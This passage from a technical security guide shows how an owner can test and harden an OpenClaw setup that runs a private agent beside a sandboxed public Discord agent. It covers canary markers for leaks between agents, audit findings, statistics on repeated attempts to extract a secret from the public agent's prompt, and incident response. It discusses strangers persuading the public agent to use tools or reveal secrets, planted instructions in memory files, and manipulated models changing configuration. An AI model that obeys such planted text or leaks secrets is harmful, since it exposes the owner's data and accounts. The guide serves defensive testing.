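| 2. Probe the accounts | `openclaw channels status --probe` | WhatsApp "personal" and Discord "default" and "community" all pass a live check |
| 3. Send one message per route | See the next table | Each message reaches the intended agent or gets no answer |
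| 4. Look for the containers | `docker ps --filter "name=openclaw-sbx-"` | One container for #help and one for the test account's private chat |
| 5. Inspect the sandbox | `openclaw sandbox explain --agent public` | Mode `all`, scope `session`, workspace access `none`, elevated mode off |
| 6. Inspect the tools | Start the gateway with `OPENCLAW_DEBUG_MODEL_PAYLOAD=tools` and ask public a question | The log lists `read` and no other tool |
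| 7. Run the audit | `openclaw security audit` | Only the findings that the owner expects |

The badge in step 1 matters because, according to OpenClaw's *Agents*, an agent with it can still receive messages that no binding covers. The owner may have set the badge with the control page's "Set default" action. If main needs the badge for background work, a catch-all binding to public on each channel keeps those messages away from main.

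The gateway has to be running for step 2. OpenClaw's *Channels* says that the command prints a configuration summary instead if it can't reach the gateway, which can be mistaken for a pass.

For step 3, the owner can run `openclaw sessions --all-agents` after each message to see which agent received it.

| Test message | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The test account mentions the community bot in #help, then in a thread | Answers from sessions that begin with `agent:public` |
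| The test account writes to the community bot privately | An answer from another `agent:public` session |
| The test account sends the community bot `/new` | "Not authorized" |
| The owner writes to the community bot | An answer from public |
| The test account writes to main's Discord bot | No answer and no new session |
| The owner writes to main on Discord and WhatsApp | Answers from `agent:main:main` |

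The bot's replies to the owner show that main's bot is working, so a crash isn't the cause of its silence towards the test account. The test account also has to share a server with main's bot. Otherwise Discord may block the message before it reaches the bot, and the test wouldn't check the allowlist.

The questions sent to the public agent should require it to look something up in the manual, so that it has to use `read` in its container. If a container is missing, `sandbox explain` should show why.

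The log in step 6 is the better way to check which tools the public agent has, because it lists the tools the gateway offered the model. Asking the agent to run a command is weaker evidence, since a model can refuse to use a tool it has, and a more persuasive stranger might get it to run the command. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* says the gateway also writes an `agents/tool-policy` log entry when a policy removes a tool, including which setting removed it.

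### Reading the security audit

The audit compares the configuration and file permissions with a list of known risks. The `--deep` option also checks the running gateway and scans the code of plugins and skills. Severity ratings are based on the settings, so a critical finding isn't evidence that anyone has broken in.

A public bot can't get a completely clean result. The following findings from OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* matter most in the running example.

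| Finding | Severity | What to make of it |
|---|---|---|
| `summary.attack_surface` | Info | An overview, which needs no change |
| `security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic` | Warning | Expected, because strangers can use the community bot |
| `channels.discord.allowlisted_groups.broad_members` | Warning | Expected, because every member may write in #help |
| `channels.discord.dm.open` | Critical | Expected for the community bot, but a serious mistake for main's |
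| `security.exposure.open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs` | Warning or critical | If the details name public, its sandbox or tools are wrong |
| `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off` | Warning | Should be absent; it means that container settings exist but the sandbox is off |
| `security.trust_model.cross_agent_session_access_default` | Info or warning | Should be absent |

The last finding concerns agents that can reach each other's sessions. It can appear when at least two agents have the `all` scope, access between agents is on, and its `allow` list is missing or empty. At least one agent must also have a session tool that the sandbox doesn't limit. OpenClaw's *Security CLI* describes how the severity then depends on the set-up:

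| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Two private agents with the default settings | Info |
| The running example without the settings that close both directions | Warning, because public has a sandbox, restricted tools and strangers |
| Every agent in a sandbox with the default limit | No finding |
| The running example with those settings | No finding |

The audit raises the severity when other settings suggest that the owner trusts the agents differently.

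The audit also reports no finding when an owner writes `allow: ["main", "public"]`, because the list isn't empty, even though those two agents can now reach each other. None of the checks in OpenClaw's catalogue tests whether a binding leads to the right agent either, so the audit can't replace the test messages.

OpenClaw lets the owner hide accepted findings with `security.audit.suppressions`. It's safer to leave `channels.discord.dm.open` visible even after accepting it, because the finding's name covers all of Discord and suppressing it could later hide that main's bot had become open.

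The `--fix` option changes open group policies to allowlists and tightens file permissions, but it doesn't remove tools, replace passwords or close access between agents. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends dealing first with any bot that combines open access with tools, and then with network exposure.

### Planting markers in main's data

A marker is a unique, harmless string that should appear only where the owner put it. If one turns up in the public agent's conversations, information has crossed between the agents. Using a different marker in each place helps identify the path the information took.

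| Marker | Where the owner puts it | What a leak would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| `walnut-heron-4821` | A text file in main's workspace | Public can read main's files |
| `copper-otter-7306` | Main's `MEMORY.md` | Public can read main's files or search its memory |
| `velvet-ibis-1958` | A WhatsApp message to main | Public can reach main's sessions or a shared collection |

Markers should look like ordinary words. OpenClaw masks strings that look like keys in some of its output, so a fake API key might leak without appearing in a search.

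The owner should first ask main for all three markers, to confirm they are in place. The test account then asks public for them in #help and in a private chat. It can ask for "the code word in the owner's notes", or give the full path of main's memory file. The questions mustn't contain the markers, or the later search will find the questions themselves.

Public's replies are the first place to look. The owner can then search OpenClaw's folder:

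```bash
grep -rlF -e "walnut-heron-4821" -e "copper-otter-7306" \
  -e "velvet-ibis-1958" ~/.openclaw
```

This prints the names of files that contain a marker. It should list files in both main's workspace and `~/.openclaw/agents/main`, which confirms that the search works. A match in `~/.openclaw/agents/public` or `~/.openclaw/sandboxes` is a leak, even if public never posted the marker.

Searching only the `.jsonl` files in each agent's `sessions` folder, as older instructions recommend, could miss a leak. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, current versions keep conversations in a database, `openclaw-agent.sqlite`.

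The logs need a separate search if they are outside this folder. OpenClaw's *Logging* gives their location as `~/.openclaw/logs`, while other pages still give the older location, `/tmp/openclaw`. The owner should search the files directly, because the `openclaw logs` command masks some of its output. Even then, a log without the marker is weak evidence, because OpenClaw's *Gateway logging* tells developers to record sizes and outcomes rather than message text.

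A leak can also reach the model provider without appearing in a reply. IMDA, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, warns that OpenClaw may send files and emails to an outside provider as context. The main agent's requests will therefore contain its markers, but the public agent's requests shouldn't. Starting the gateway with `OPENCLAW_DEBUG_MODEL_PAYLOAD=full-redacted` logs a shortened copy of each request, and the session key in the log shows which agent sent it. A marker late in a long prompt may be missing from the shortened copy. The owner should restart without the setting afterwards, because it puts private text in the logs.

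To check for web requests, the test account can ask public to open a unique address on a website whose server log the owner can read. Public has no web tool, so it shouldn't make a request. Discord may still fetch the page to create a link preview, so a request in the log didn't necessarily come from public.

### Planting a marker in public's data

The same test works in reverse. The test account mentions the community bot in #help and includes the code word `lantern-quince-6042` in its question. The owner later asks main what code word someone posted in #help, without giving the word itself.

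Main shouldn't be able to repeat information given only to public. If it does, its transcript will show how it got the information. A call to a session tool means the settings between the agents are wrong. If main opened public's database through its shell, the cause is shell access, which those settings can't block.

This test should use a plain marker rather than an instruction to main. If main didn't follow an instruction, the owner wouldn't know whether main had failed to find the text or had read it without following it. After the tests, the owner can remove the markers and reset the sessions that contain them.

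### What repeated tries can show

Most of the tests so far check fixed rules. If the gateway sends the test account's private message to the public agent once, it should do so again as long as the software and settings stay the same. Repeating the same test therefore adds almost nothing, and the time is better spent testing other cases, such as threads or a newly added account.

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the owner puts a marker in the public agent's instructions and tells the agent to keep it private. The agent can see the marker, so only the model's judgement protects it, and one refusal to reveal it is poor evidence that the agent will always refuse.

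If each try has an independent chance *p* of leaking the marker, the chance of no leak in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 tries without a leak, the 95% upper limit on *p* comes from setting that chance to 5%:

`(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099`

The leak rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A model with a higher rate would complete all 300 tries without a leak less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same limit. The costs below use the earlier estimate of 20 cents per message.

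| Tries without a leak | 95% upper limit on the leak rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $2 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $20 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $600 |

Even if the true leak rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, the chance of at least one leak within 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A model with that rate would still have a 22% chance of passing the 300-try test.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent and the chance of success stays the same. Each try should start in a fresh session, because earlier refusals or partial answers can influence the next reply. Sending one question 300 times measures only the leak rate for that question.

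Attackers keep the messages that work, change those that don't and share their successes, rather than choosing messages at random. Suppose one wording in a thousand always gets the marker and the others never do. An owner who tries 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of missing the one that works. The owner would then conclude that the rate is below 1%, but an attacker who finds that wording succeeds every time they use it.

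In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Fable 5.1, described earlier, success was uneven across scenarios. On average, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but nine of the 40 scenarios had no successes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, every scenario would almost certainly have had at least one.

Repeated tries are useful for comparing two models or finding an obvious weakness, but they can't show that a secret is safe in the public agent's prompt.

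### When to repeat the tests

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| An OpenClaw upgrade | All seven checks and the markers in both directions |
| A new account, binding or agent | Steps 1 to 3 and the audit |
| A new tool, plugin or skill | Steps 5 and 6, the audit with `--deep`, and the markers |
| A change to the sandbox | Steps 4 and 5 and the markers in main's data |
| A new model for public | The repeated tries |

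Upgrades need the full set of tests because a release can change a default without changing the owner's file. One release opened access between agents this way. The audit changes too. OpenClaw's July 2026 description of it didn't list the check for access between agents, so a clean result from that time isn't evidence about the current default.

Saving the output of `openclaw security audit --json` after each successful test makes new findings easier to spot. After a change to the sandbox, `openclaw sandbox list` shows whether each container matches the current settings, according to OpenClaw's *Sandbox CLI* (May 2026 version).

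### Responding to a suspected breach

A marker in a public reply, mail the owner didn't send, or an unexplained change to the bindings is reason enough to act before knowing the cause. *Agent Incident Runbook*, on solomonneas.dev, attributes most mistakes in such situations to doing sensible things in the wrong order, such as reading logs while the agent is still running.

The owner should disconnect the community bot first:

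```bash
openclaw channels remove --agent main --channel discord --account community
```

This disables the account but keeps its settings. Without `--account`, the command would disable the default account, which is main's bot, and leave the public one running. The `--agent` option only sets which agent's workspace the command searches for channel plugins, and doesn't route anything to main. Without it, the command can fail on a gateway with several agents. The full command is worth saving somewhere convenient in advance.

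If a stranger may have reached main or the host, the owner should stop the whole gateway, which is also the first step in OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*. Disconnecting the bot isn't enough because a running task can keep its access, as the Trail of Bits audit found. If the computer no longer responds normally, the owner can reset the bot's token on Discord's website from another device.

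The next step is to copy `~/.openclaw` and any logs stored elsewhere to another disk. OpenClaw's guide leaves collecting evidence until last, but copying first is usually better because OpenClaw's daily log files disappear after 24 hours and the public agent's settings remove idle containers after two hours. If someone is visibly abusing a key, the owner should revoke it immediately, before copying anything. The owner should encrypt the copy because it contains passwords and private conversations.

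The owner then replaces the credentials that the attacker could have reached. If the attacker controlled only public's replies, the bot's Discord token and public's model key are a sensible minimum. If they ran code on the host, the credentials to replace include the gateway's token or password, main's model keys, both agents' channel logins and every mail or other account that main could use. The owner should do this from a clean device and revoke the old credentials as well as creating new ones, because logging out in OpenClaw doesn't prove that the service has cancelled a token.

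The services' own sent mail and login histories may show what the attacker did. Anthropic uses the same kind of evidence when testing Claude Tag, which connects Claude to Slack. The administrator checks the connected service's own log for the agent's action instead of relying on the agent's reply.

After that, the owner should read both agents' `AGENTS.md`, `SOUL.md`, `USER.md` and memory files in a text editor. Asking main to review them would expose it to any planted instruction while it still had its tools. The review is much easier if the workspaces are in a private Git repository, as OpenClaw recommends, because Git can show every changed line.

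Skills, scheduled jobs, bindings and tool policies need the same attention. An OSV advisory describes a flaw in versions before 2026.4.23 that let a manipulated model with the `gateway` tool make unsafe configuration changes. Those changes could survive a restart, so restarting the gateway isn't a reliable fix.

Finally, the owner can restore the affected files from a backup made before the breach. OpenClaw's *Backup* describes archives that include the configuration, credentials and sessions, and optionally the workspaces. An old archive may bring back the setting that caused the breach and the credentials the owner has just revoked, so the owner needs to correct both before starting the gateway. If the attacker ran commands on the host, the owner should reinstall the operating system, because restoring OpenClaw's files isn't enough.

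The owner should reconnect the community bot last, after the seven checks and the marker tests have passed again. If the owner still can't explain how the information crossed between agents, the public agent should return only on a separate machine.
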